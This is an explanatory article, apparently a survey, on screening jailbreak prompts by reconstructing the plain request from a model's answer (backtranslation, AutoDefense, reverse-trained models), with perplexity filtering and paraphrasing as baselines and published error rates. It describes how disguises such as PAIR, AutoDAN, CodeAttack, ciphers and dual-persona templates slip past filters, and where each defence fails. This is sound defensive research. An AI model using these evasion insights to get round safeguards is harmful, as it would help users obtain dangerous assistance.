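# Using language models to reconstruct or predict malicious prompts for input screening

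## What prompt screening does and why disguised requests get through

Some people who use public large language models ask for help with a fraud, a weapon or a break-in. Prompt screening means checking what a user has asked for and withholding the answer if the request is harmful. This is fairly easy when the user asks openly, but hard when the user rewrites the request to hide its purpose. One family of defences against disguised requests uses a language model to work out what the user is after, or to predict what hostile users will send next. These defences then screen the text that the language model produces, either instead of the prompt or alongside it.

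The target model is the model being protected, which writes the answers. Its developer first protects it through safety training. Once the model can use language and follow instructions, the developer trains it further on examples where the right response to a harmful request is a refusal, a short message declining to help. The operator of a service can add separate checks around the model. An input filter is a classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe, and an output filter does the same for the answer. If either filter labels its text unsafe, the user gets a stock refusal. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such checks, describes the trade-off between them. An input filter can stop a bad prompt before the target model spends any computation on it, while an output filter can examine the actual answer but must wait for it.

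### Plain requests and disguised ones

All these defences exploit the fact that a target model may refuse a harmful request stated openly (the plain request) but answer the same request in disguise. A jailbreak prompt is a prompt worded or altered to get the model to answer a request it would refuse in plain form.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons for the gap. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns from far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it can read encodings and rare languages in which nobody taught it to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas got on-topic answers to all 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's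 and Anthropic's safety testing, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest models at the time. Wei and colleagues also argued that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it guards, since a weaker one will miss disguises that the model can read, which is a good part of the case for screening with a language model.

The gap is smaller on later models but has not closed. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 16 attacks on six now-superseded hosted models, using 100 harmful requests. They chose half the requests because models tended to answer them when asked plainly and half because models tended not to, so the rates for plain requests below are not typical of everyday use.

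| Target model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to disguised requests, mean of 16 attacks | Same, most effective attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| gemini-3-flash | 3.0% | 9.2% | 36.0% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 68.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 26.0% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| deepseek-v3 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 91.0% |

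The last column matters more than the mean, because an attacker needs only one disguise that works. A low figure can also be misleading. Ministral-8B, a small open model in the same tests, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% of the disguised ones. Hong and colleagues found cases in which small models like this one answered the plain request but failed to decode the disguised version. A more capable model might well decode the disguised request and answer it.

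Two studies of small open models examined how disguising a prompt changes the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction, and the further a new prompt's activations point along it, the more strongly the model represents the property that separates the two sets. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

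In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that other disguises can suppress the harm signal itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, a persona framing called DAN suppressed only refusal. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harm signal instead, and CodeAttack, which rewrites the request as code, suppressed both. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the harm signal for DAN and PAIR was about as strong as in answers to openly harmful requests, but by then the model was already complying. For CodeAttack it recovered only weakly. The answer therefore often reveals a harmful purpose that the prompt hid, but checking the answer will probably work least well against code-like disguises.

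### The set-up in symbols, and how to count errors

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) defines a successful attack formally. An attack method A turns a plain request S₀ into a disguised prompt S = A(S₀, M), where M is the target model, and the model answers with M(S). A judge J then compares an answer R with the plain request, giving J(S₀, R) = 1 if R fulfils S₀ and 0 if R is a refusal. The attack has worked when J(S₀, M(S)) = 1.

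A defence D wraps the model M to produce a defended system, D∘M. The defence succeeds against a prompt S when J(S₀, (D∘M)(S)) = 0. The attacker may have developed S against the defended system, using its responses, in which case S = A(S₀, D∘M). This is an adaptive attack, and it is usually a much harder test for the defence.

The judge gets S₀, not S, and this choice can greatly change the results. Hong and colleagues ran the same automatic judge twice on the same saved answers to one attack. When given the disguised prompt, the judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the attack. When given the plain request, it marked 3% to 18% harmful. The cut-off matters too. Wang, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 10 and counted a defence as successful if the rating was 9 or lower. They used this generous rule for the defence success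 rates in their paper, except those for persuasion prompts, which they scored with a different GPT-4 judge.

The error rates themselves are simple. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreak prompts through an input filter.

- The filter blocks 30 of the harmless prompts. The false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts blocked, is 3%.
- The filter lets 20 of the jailbreak prompts through. The false negative rate, the share of harmful prompts let through, is 20%.
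- The target model refuses 8 of those 20 on its own and gives harmful answers to the other 12. The attack success rate is 12 out of 100, or 12%, and the defence success rate is one minus this, 88%.

The attack success rate therefore mixes the work of the filter with the work of the safety training behind it, and the same filter will look better in front of a model that refuses more. It also says nothing about harmless users. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, a crude output filter that matched phrases cut the mean attack success rate on hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, and it lowered their accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points. (How many of the prompts a filter blocks are really harmless depends on how rare attacks are in the traffic, too.)

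### Perplexity filtering and paraphrasing

Two early defences worked directly on the prompt, and the way they failed explains later designs. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both against GCG, an attack that uses an optimiser to find a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish.

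Gibberish is improbable text, and a language model can measure how improbable. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, the log perplexity is the average of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it, and the prompt passes the filter if

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) < T

for some threshold T. Jain and colleagues set T at the highest value found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filter would react to the appended string and not to the request. A second version of the filter computes the average over windows of ten tokens and blocks the prompt if any window exceeds its threshold, which stops a long normal passage from diluting a short burst of nonsense.

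Against the attack as it then stood, this let through at most 1% of the attack prompts on five models of about seven billion parameters. The optimisers of 2023 also struggled to find strings that were both fluent and effective. But the filters also blocked ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval set, about 6% on average for the plain filter and about 9% for the windowed one. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on one model to 16% on another. Jain and colleagues judged that losing one harmless query in ten would be untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence.

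The deeper problem is that perplexity measures fluency, not harm. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same split for a related attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. A perplexity threshold did extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable text. The paper also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so false alarms are likely to affect people who paste them in.

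Paraphrasing takes the opposite approach and blocks nothing. An auxiliary model, meaning a second language model used only for screening, rewrites the prompt, and the target model answers the rewritten version. A faithful rewriting should keep the request and lose the exact tokens that the attack depends on. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo for the rewriting and got these attack success rates:

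| Target model | Plain request, no attack | Attack, no paraphrase | Attack, paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate to roughly that of the plain request, which is the most it can be expected to do. It barely helped on Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without a disguise. All later defences that recover the plain request and rely on the target model to refuse it have the same limitation. Paraphrasing also lowered answer quality on harmless instructions by 10% to 15%, apparently in part because the auxiliary model sometimes answered the prompt instead of rewording it.

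Paraphrasing is less effective against fluent disguises. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful requests with models from 2023. With Vicuna-13B as the target model, paraphrasing had a defence success rate of 84% against GCG but 30% against AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The rate was 4% against PAIR when PAIR could react to the defended system. GPT-3.5-turbo with paraphrasing withstood 38% of a set of prompts that rely on persuasion. Results also depend on the target model. Llama-2-13B, which had stronger safety training, withstood all the AutoDAN prompts after paraphrasing.

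In one worked case, PAIR had disguised a request for help with a theft as role-play. The paraphrase replaced words with synonyms but kept the role, the scenario and the instructions about how to reply, and GPT-3.5-turbo answered it. A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it also preserves a disguise that consists of meaning (a story, a role, a justification) rather than odd tokens.

Operators train input filters on examples of jailbreak prompts. According to *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these filters do well on attacks close to their training data, but new disguises keep appearing, and widening the coverage tends to increase refusals of harmless requests.

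### Where to find the request without the disguise

Yin and colleagues observe that many jailbreak prompts keep the harmful goal and only reorganise the information needed to express it. The prompts must preserve the goal, or the target model could not carry out the request. If the request is still recoverable, a defence can try to reconstruct it and then judge the reconstructed text. Defences of this kind differ mainly in where they start.

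In one screening method, an auxiliary model reads the target model's draft answer before the user sees it and guesses from the draft alone what the user asked. This guess is called a reconstructed prompt. In backtranslation, designed by Wang, Bai and colleagues, the system then gives the reconstructed prompt to the target model and treats a refusal as a sign that the original prompt was harmful (a refusal test). This approach is attractive because the attacker writes the prompt but controls the answer only indirectly, and measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest that answers often reveal the purpose of the request.

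This method runs the prompt before judging it, since the algorithm's first step is to compute M(S), the model's response. Screening therefore happens after the prompt reaches the model but before the answer reaches the user. This mostly affects running cost for a chatbot that only writes text, but it leaves a security gap when the model can send messages or spend money. As Hong and colleagues note, a check on the output cannot undo an action the model has already taken through a tool. An operator who needs the verdict first has to use one of the other methods or withhold the tools until the check is done.

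A defence can also ask an auxiliary model to state plainly what the user wants, and it then judges that statement. This needs no draft answer, but the auxiliary model has to read the attacker's own words. Yin and colleagues object that the defence then depends on interpreting the prompt correctly, which the disguise was written to prevent.

In their own design, an auxiliary model reduces the prompt to a structured summary, rebuilds a prompt from the summary alone, and compares the result with the original. A poor reconstruction suggests a disguised request, since a request scattered across odd structures may be lost in the process, whereas an ordinary request should be preserved.

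In the remaining route, defenders start from known attacks before any prompt arrives, have a language model write the variants they expect to see next, and train or update an input filter on those variants. Because the slow work happens in advance, the check on a live prompt can be quick, but its accuracy is limited by how well the variants predict the attacks that arrive.

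## Guessing the prompt from the model's answer

Backtranslation needs no training and adds only two model calls, one to reconstruct the prompt and one to test whether the model refuses it. Wang, Bai and colleagues published the method in February 2024.

### The algorithm step by step

Let S be the user's prompt, M the target model and B the auxiliary model.

1. The target model writes a draft answer, O = M(S).
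2. If O is a refusal, the user gets a fixed refusal message and the procedure stops.
3. Otherwise the auxiliary model reads O and writes a reconstructed prompt, S′ = B(O).
4. The system checks whether O is a plausible answer to S′. If it is not, the user gets O and the procedure stops.
5. If it is, the target model answers the reconstructed prompt, giving O′ = M(S′).
6. If O′ is a refusal, the user gets the fixed refusal message. Otherwise the user gets O.

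The defence uses the second answer, O′, only for the refusal test and never shows it to the user. A harmless user who passes the test therefore gets the same answer that the target model would have given without the defence. Paraphrasing cannot offer this, because the model answers a reworded prompt. The refusal message is always the same, since an attacker might learn something useful from variations.

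The auxiliary model sees the draft answer but not the prompt, so it never reads the attacker's instructions directly. It is told to guess the user's request and, if several requests would fit, to give the most harmful one. This is sensible when the draft is a burglary plan, but if the draft is harmless and ambiguous, the auxiliary model can produce a request that nobody made, which the target model may then refuse.

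Step 4 exists to catch these bad guesses. The system computes the average log-likelihood of the first N tokens of the draft, given the reconstructed prompt:

l = (1/N) Σᵢ log P_M(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to N

Here Oᵢ is the i-th token of the draft and P_M is the probability the target model assigns to it. This is the log perplexity from the previous section with the sign reversed, except that the probabilities are also conditioned on the reconstructed prompt. Wang and colleagues used N = 150 and a threshold γ of −2.0. Since e⁻² is about 0.135, a draft passes if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is more than about 13.5%.

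When a draft answer fails the check, the user receives it without any refusal test, even if it is harmful. The check can therefore prevent a refusal but never cause one. Moving γ closer to zero requires a closer match, so more drafts reach the user untested. Wang and colleagues left the check out for GPT-3.5-turbo because it needs token probabilities, which they did not have for that model. A company running its own closed model could include the check.

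The refusal detection in steps 2 and 6 is crude. The system searches the answer for any of 28 phrases and counts a match anywhere as a refusal. Most are typical refusal openings, but the list also includes the words "illegal", "unethical" and "OpenAI". A helpful answer about whether something is illegal would therefore count as a refusal. A harmful answer with a legal warning would too, and the system would block it at step 2 without reconstructing a prompt. Some of the defence's measured success may come from this word matching.

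In the theft case where paraphrasing failed, the auxiliary model used only GPT-3.5-turbo's draft to reconstruct a bare request to steal from a valuable target. The reconstruction left out the role and the reply instructions, which had survived paraphrasing. GPT-3.5-turbo refused the reconstructed request, so the user got the refusal message. The reconstruction also didn't name the intended victim, a charity, but this didn't matter because it only had to include enough of the request to trigger a refusal.

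### Results against fixed attacks

Wang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and three target models: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-13B. They also used Vicuna-13B as the auxiliary model. The table gives defence success rates against attacks that were not adapted to the defence, and each request accounts for two percentage points.

Two of the other defences in the table, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing, work on the prompt. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes and refuses if the target model refuses most of them. The response check works on the draft answer, as backtranslation does, but asks the target model to rate the draft's harmfulness from 1 to 10.

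| Attack | Target model | No defence | Better of SmoothLLM and paraphrasing | Response check | Backtranslation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | GPT-3.5-turbo | 94% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| GCG | Llama-2-13B | 66% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 92% | 30% | 98% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5-turbo | 36% | 78% | 66% | 88% |
| PAIR | Llama-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 80% | 32% | 94% |
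| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5-turbo (older version) | 64% | 72% | 96% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2-13B | 40% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 4% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
| Persuasion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 8% | 38% | 30% | 70% |

Backtranslation's clearest gains are on Vicuna-13B, where the other defences did badly against AutoDAN. Its defence success rate on Vicuna also exceeded 90% against each fixed prefix tested, mostly role-play scripts that users had shared online.

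The comparison with the response check is the most informative, since both defences use the same text. Vicuna was poor at rating harm, yet it refused most reconstructed requests. Models learn to refuse in training, whereas grading an answer against guidelines is an extra task. However, the comparison probably makes backtranslation look somewhat better than it is, because Vicuna and Llama-2 rated so many harmless answers as violations that Wang and colleagues blocked only drafts rated 10 on those models, compared with 5 or more on GPT-3.5-turbo.

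Showing the target model a single demonstration before the prompt worked better than backtranslation against persuasion, with a defence success rate of 90% compared with 70%. Against AutoDAN on Vicuna, the demonstration had a success rate of only 22%.

Most of these results depend on the generous rule described earlier, which counts even an answer rated 9 out of 10 for harm as a successful defence. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 49 models, uses the same cut-off, which comes from the work on PAIR.

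The effect of the judge's leniency depends on the target model. Backtranslation returns either the draft or a refusal, and 92% of Vicuna's undefended drafts under GCG scored the full 10. For that share to fall to 2%, the defence must have replaced about nine in ten drafts with refusals, so leniency explains little of this result. On Llama-2-13B, 66% of the undefended answers scored below 10, so the defence's perfect score there could include partly harmful answers that it let through. Only the persuasion prompts were judged strictly, with any rating above 1 on a five-point scale counted as a successful attack. Backtranslation's lowest figure in the table also came from these prompts, although the attack differs as well as the judge.

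### Answer quality, the threshold and the auxiliary model

To measure the effect on harmless users, Wang and colleagues ran the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions and tasks, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. With backtranslation, the average rating fell from 8.71 to 8.60 on GPT-3.5-turbo, from 7.36 to 7.26 on Llama-2-13B and from 6.80 to 6.34 on Vicuna-13B. SmoothLLM lowered the average by between 0.9 and 1.6 points on the same models.

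They then varied the likelihood threshold on Vicuna, using PAIR as the attack.

| Setting | Defence success rate | Answer quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| Backtranslation without the check | 94% | 6.11 |
| Threshold −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
| Threshold −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

At a setting of −2.0, the check recovered about a third of the lost quality without letting any more attacks through. The stricter setting of −1.0 gained another 0.06 points of quality but let through two more attacks out of 50.

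These drops in average quality look small, but they must come almost entirely from refusals, because a harmless user gets either the original answer or a refusal. If a refused prompt scores about 1, the 0.46-point drop on Vicuna corresponds to roughly six wrongly refused prompts out of 80, and the drop without the check corresponds to nine or ten. The same calculation gives about one refused prompt on GPT-3.5-turbo. This is only a rough estimate, but a false positive rate near 8% would put Vicuna's result in the same range as the perplexity filters whose false positive rates Jain and colleagues considered too high.

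The choice of auxiliary model made little difference. With Vicuna as the target, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna itself all gave defence success rates between 92% and 98% against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and answer quality scores between 6.16 and 6.42. The pairing of Vicuna with itself against AutoDAN appears as 92% in this comparison and 96% in the main results, so a four-point difference means little. A small auxiliary model therefore seems good enough for plain English answers, which helps keep running costs down. However, all three models date from 2023, and the result may not extend to answers that a small model has difficulty interpreting.

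### AutoDefense

Backtranslation, like paraphrasing, works only if the target model refuses the plain request. Vicuna had no particular safety training, but it had still learned to refuse often enough for the defense to work. In separate tests on a different set of harmful questions, Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers to only about 9% when asked plainly.

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removed this dependence. It also works only from the draft answer, but an auxiliary model gives the verdict and the target model plays no further part. The full version uses three agents in turn, each a language model with its own instructions and role. The first describes the intention behind the draft. The second infers several undisguised prompts that could have produced it. The third reads both analyses and judges whether the draft is valid. If it is invalid, it is replaced with a fixed refusal.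 A coordinator passes messages between the agents, and each agent is given a copy of OpenAI's usage policy to follow. In a simpler version, one agent does all three steps in a single pass.

As in backtranslation, the prompt is inferred because a plain request should trigger the safety training of whichever model reads it. Backtranslation then bases its verdict on whether the target model refuses the request, whereas the third agent has to reach a verdict by reasoning, which makes the choice of auxiliary model much more important.

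Zeng and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 with 390 harmful questions, five times each, using a template with instructions to avoid the usual refusal phrases and start the answer with set wording. They counted an answer as harmful if GPT-4 rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, a stricter rule than the one used for most of the backtranslation results. Without a defence, 55.74% of attacks succeeded. Three agents running on LLaMA-2-13b cut this to 7.95%, and the single agent cut it to 9.44%. Llama Guard, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, reduced it to 21.28% when given both the prompt and the answer.

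For false positives they used 1,000 harmless instruction–answer pairs. These are some of the results with different auxiliary models:

| Auxiliary model | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False positives, one agent | False positives, three agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
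| LLaMA-2-70b | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
| Vicuna-13b | 26.00% | 26.15% | 2.88% | 0.38% |

Splitting the work among three agents lowered both error rates for only two of the nine auxiliary models tested, LLaMA-2-13b and Vicuna-33b. The headline result comes from one of these two. For the other seven, the split lowered one rate and raised the other, so extra agents mostly seem to make the system stricter or more lenient, depending on the model.

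The inferred prompts were more clearly useful as input to a trained classifier. Llama Guard works better when it is given a prompt as well as an answer, so Zeng and colleagues added it as a fourth agent and gave it the inferred prompts. When the other agents used LLaMA-2-7b, this cut the false positive rate from 37.32% to 6.80% but raised the attack success rate from 3.13% to 11.08%. A single agent using the same model had about the same attack success rate, but well over twice the false positive rate.

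In one worked example, a question about which stocks to buy gets past the single agent, but the three-agent version blocks the answer as unlicensed financial advice. Zeng and colleagues count the answer as harmful and present the block as a success for the defence, though many operators would call it a false positive.

### Is an answer harder to manipulate than a prompt?

Both designs assume that the attacker has much less control over the answer than over the prompt. This assumption is reasonable because a disguise consists largely of instructions to the model, which do not normally reappear in the answer. For the attack to succeed, the answer must also contain what the attacker wanted. The results on Vicuna and the measurements by Chua and colleagues support this argument.

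But the prompt also determines the form of the answer. The theft prompt specified the opening sentence of the reply, and GPT-3.5-turbo used it. That did not prevent reconstruction, though other forms might. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the auxiliary model may be unable to handle attacks that use ciphers. If the answer itself is encoded, the auxiliary model has to decode it before guessing the prompt, and the small models that let the method run with little compute are the least likely to manage this. Backtranslation also did worse when PAIR could query the defended system.

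More direct evidence comes from Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, who reran AutoDefense with the original attack template and two others. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and also served as the agents, and GPT-4.1 decided which answers were really harmful. (Wit and Pang call a harmful answer that gets through a "false positive", the reverse of the usage here.)

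| Attack template | Harmful answers let through, one agent | Same, three agents | Harmless answers blocked, one agent | Same, three agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 of 190 | 41 of 190 | 27 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| BetterDan | 5 of 116 | 31 of 116 | 200 of 274 | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 6 of 215 | 139 of 215 | 110 of 175 | 19 of 175 |

With the JB template, the attacker's prompt makes the target model answer twice, first in its normal voice and then as an unrestricted persona. The first part is often a refusal, which tended to make the agents treat the whole answer as acceptable. With three agents, 65% of the harmful answers passed the screening.

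The single agent in this experiment judged the answer directly, while the larger versions inferred a prompt. So the screening was more lenient when it included reconstruction, at least with GPT-3.5 in every role. One likely reason is that a reconstructed prompt can make harmful material look educational. In one case the answer listed programming languages that malware authors commonly use, and the agents called it factual and aimed at cybersecurity education. GPT-4.1 had labelled the answer harmful, though that label is debatable.

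The single agent's heavy blocking is less damaging than it looks in the table. The "harmless" answers were all replies to jailbreak prompts, and many were already refusals, so replacing them with another refusal does little harm. The experiment included no ordinary users. For an operator mainly worried about missed attacks, the simplest version was the best of the three on every template.

On balance, examining the answer works better than examining the prompt when the attack uses a fixed disguise and the model replies in ordinary prose. The advantage shrinks when the attacker dictates the reply's structure or encoding.

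### Tests on newer models

Wit and Pang's 2025 test of AutoDefense used an older model, GPT-3.5, as both target and defender. Hong and colleagues tested backtranslation more recently on the six hosted models from the first table of the previous section, which include gpt-5.2, gemini-3-flash and claude-sonnet-4, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the auxiliary model. Averaged over 16 attacks, backtranslation reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to 4.6%. On five small open models and 20 attacks, the rate fell from 37.9% to 10.3%. The weaker result on the open models fits the method's dependence on safety training, because they answered 36.0% of the plain requests and the hosted models only 10.3%.

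In the same test, harmless users got much worse results. On the hosted models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 89.2% to 10.7%, and the score for following precise instructions fell by 60.0 points. Yet refusals rose by only 5.3 points on the multiple-choice questions and 2.6 points on open-ended tasks.

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues is unlikely to produce this pattern. It gives the user either the original answer or a refusal, so it should not lose much more accuracy than it adds in refusals. The likely explanation is a variant that sends the user the answer to the reconstructed prompt. Hong and colleagues mention in their settings returning the "transformed response when configured", and another implementation, PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.back_translate*, has a similar option that is off by default. If the draft answer is a single letter,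 nobody can recover the question from it, and the answer to the guessed question will be useless. An accuracy of about 11%, well below random guessing among four options, is consistent with this explanation.

On the open models, the defence also turned a safe response to a plain request into a harmful one in 3.2% of cases. This should almost never happen if the system can only pass on the draft or refuse.

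Implementations also differ in smaller ways. PandaGuard's version computes the likelihood with the auxiliary model instead of the target model, and it looks for only three or four refusal phrases instead of 28. An operator who installs "backtranslation" from a library may therefore get error rates very different from the published ones.

If Hong and colleagues tested the variant, their figures give a rough idea of how the original would perform on the hosted models. The extra refusals should be similar, so harmless users would probably lose a few percent of their answers and receive the rest unchanged. Attack success could be higher than 4.6%, because an attacker who passed the refusal test would receive the original harmful draft instead of a new answer to an approximate version of the request.

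## Models trained to run from answer to question

Backtranslation guesses the user's request once, using an ordinary language model trained to go from questions to answers. A model trained in the opposite direction might guess better, and several guesses might be safer than one. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) tested both ideas with models from Google's PaLM 2 family and a GPT-3.5 input filter, all of which are now old.

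### Training on reversed text

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text x of n tokens, it splits the probability of the whole text into

P(x) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A reverse model predicts each token from the ones after it:

P(x) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

Both formulas follow exactly from the chain rule of probability. A reverse model needs no new architecture. The developer splits the training text into tokens, reverses their order and trains the model as usual. In slides on the same work, Yerram, Addepalli and colleagues give the example question "What is this?" and answer "This is an apple." The reversed text starts with "apple an is This" and ends with "this is What", so the question follows the answer.

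To guess the question, the system gives the reverse model the draft answer backwards, then a short reversed cue indicating that a question comes next. The model writes the question from last word to first, and the system puts the words back in order.

Yerram and colleagues compared this backward model with a forward one, which is an ordinary language model that sees the draft followed by a phrase such as "is the answer to question:" and continues from there. The forward model needs no special training, whereas they trained the backward one from scratch. Each came in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version, which had further training on examples of instructions and answers. (They also trained a model on text in both directions, but left it out of the safety tests.)

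Guessing the question is often easier than guessing the answer. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, a paper on a later reverse model, show this with entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. For a question X and an answer Y,

H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

Each conditional entropy is the joint entropy of the pair minus the entropy of the known part. Answers tend to be longer and more varied than questions, so the entropy of the answer, H(Y), is usually larger than that of the question, H(X). Knowing the answer therefore usually leaves less uncertainty about the question than knowing the question leaves about the answer. A one-letter answer to a long question is an exception.

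Training on reversed text probably helps, but not reliably. In a test unrelated to safety, Yerram and colleagues took 16 answers from Gemini Pro 1.0 to each question and picked the one that made the question most probable. The chosen answers beat a GPT-4 reference 32.4% of the time when the backward model scored them and 29.2% when the forward model did. With answers from another model, Mixtral 8x22B, both models' choices won about 32% of the time.

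### From a disguised prompt to an ordinary question

The defence adds a second stage to an existing input filter.

1. The input filter checks the user's prompt. If it labels the prompt unsafe, the system blocks it.
2. Otherwise the target model writes a draft answer.
3. The auxiliary model, which may be the backward or the forward one, reads the draft and generates N reconstructed prompts.
4. The same input filter labels each reconstructed prompt.
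5. If it labels more than a threshold number τ of them unsafe, the system blocks the draft. Otherwise the user gets the draft.

Yerram and colleagues describe this as projecting the disguised prompt back into the space of plain questions seen in training. The filter should be much more likely to catch such a question than a prompt in an unfamiliar disguise.

Bayes' theorem suggests why the guesses should come out plain. For a question q and an answer a,

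P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

A good guess at the prompt has to explain the answer and be something a person is likely to write. An elaborate role-play may explain the answer very well, but it is far rarer in training text than a direct question. Its prior probability, P(q), is therefore lower, which shifts the guesses towards the direct question.

P(q) matters a lot in practice. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts that would make a language model give a chosen answer to a factual question. Maximising only P(a | q) tended to produce unreadable strings. Sampling with P(q) included, starting from a reverse model's guess, produced more readable prompts than any other method in the comparison.

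A plain guess may still look harmless, though. If a draft would answer a chemistry student's question as well as a poisoner's, most guesses will resemble the student's question because it is much more common. Backtranslation therefore tells the auxiliary model to prefer the most harmful request that fits. The method of Yerram and colleagues gives no such instruction and relies on some of the N guesses being incriminating, so it should produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

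The filter in this defence has to be good at recognising plain harmful questions, whereas backtranslation relies on the target model to refuse them.

Filtering the draft answer directly would be simpler than reconstructing a prompt from it, but Yerram and colleagues argue that output filters overreact to alarming words in neutral contexts. On 100 human-labelled examples from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks, GPT-3.5 missed 32.6% of the harmful cases and blocked 15.8% of the harmless ones when it filtered answers. It missed 25.6% of the harmful cases when it filtered prompts. Only 43 of the examples were harmful, so the difference in misses is three cases, which is weak support for adding a reconstruction stage.

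### The voting rule

Suppose the filter flags each guess with probability p, independently of the others. The number of flagged guesses, T, then follows a binomial distribution, and the system blocks the draft with probability

P(T > τ) = Σₖ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from τ + 1 to N

Suppose N = 10 and the flag rate is 50% for guesses from harmful prompts and 5% for guesses from harmless ones.

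| Block if more than this many guesses are flagged | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 94.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 17.2% | almost none |

A single guess would block 50% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. Voting is attractive because ten guesses with a threshold of 2 would block many more of the harmful prompts and far fewer of the harmless ones.

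Real guesses aren't independent, because the same auxiliary model writes them all from the same draft and the same filter checks them. If the draft looks innocent, all ten guesses will probably look innocent too.

Suppose half of the harmful prompts lead to revealing drafts, for which the filter flags 95% of guesses, and the other half lead to innocent-looking drafts, for which it flags 5%. The average flag rate is still 50%, but the vote blocks nearly all the revealing drafts and about 1% of the innocent-looking ones. It therefore stops just over half of the attacks, hardly more than a single guess would. Voting may not help harmless users either. If the 5% flag rate on their prompts comes from one prompt in twenty for which every guess looks bad, voting still blocks that one in twenty.

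The published error rates look much more like this second case. With the pretrained backward model, the vote blocked 47% of one set of jailbreak prompts at a threshold of 2 and 31% at a threshold of 6. If every prompt had the same flag rate and the guesses were independent, a block rate of 47% at a threshold of 2 would imply less than 2% at a threshold of 6, for any N. So the filter must have flagged most of the guesses for some prompts and very few for others.

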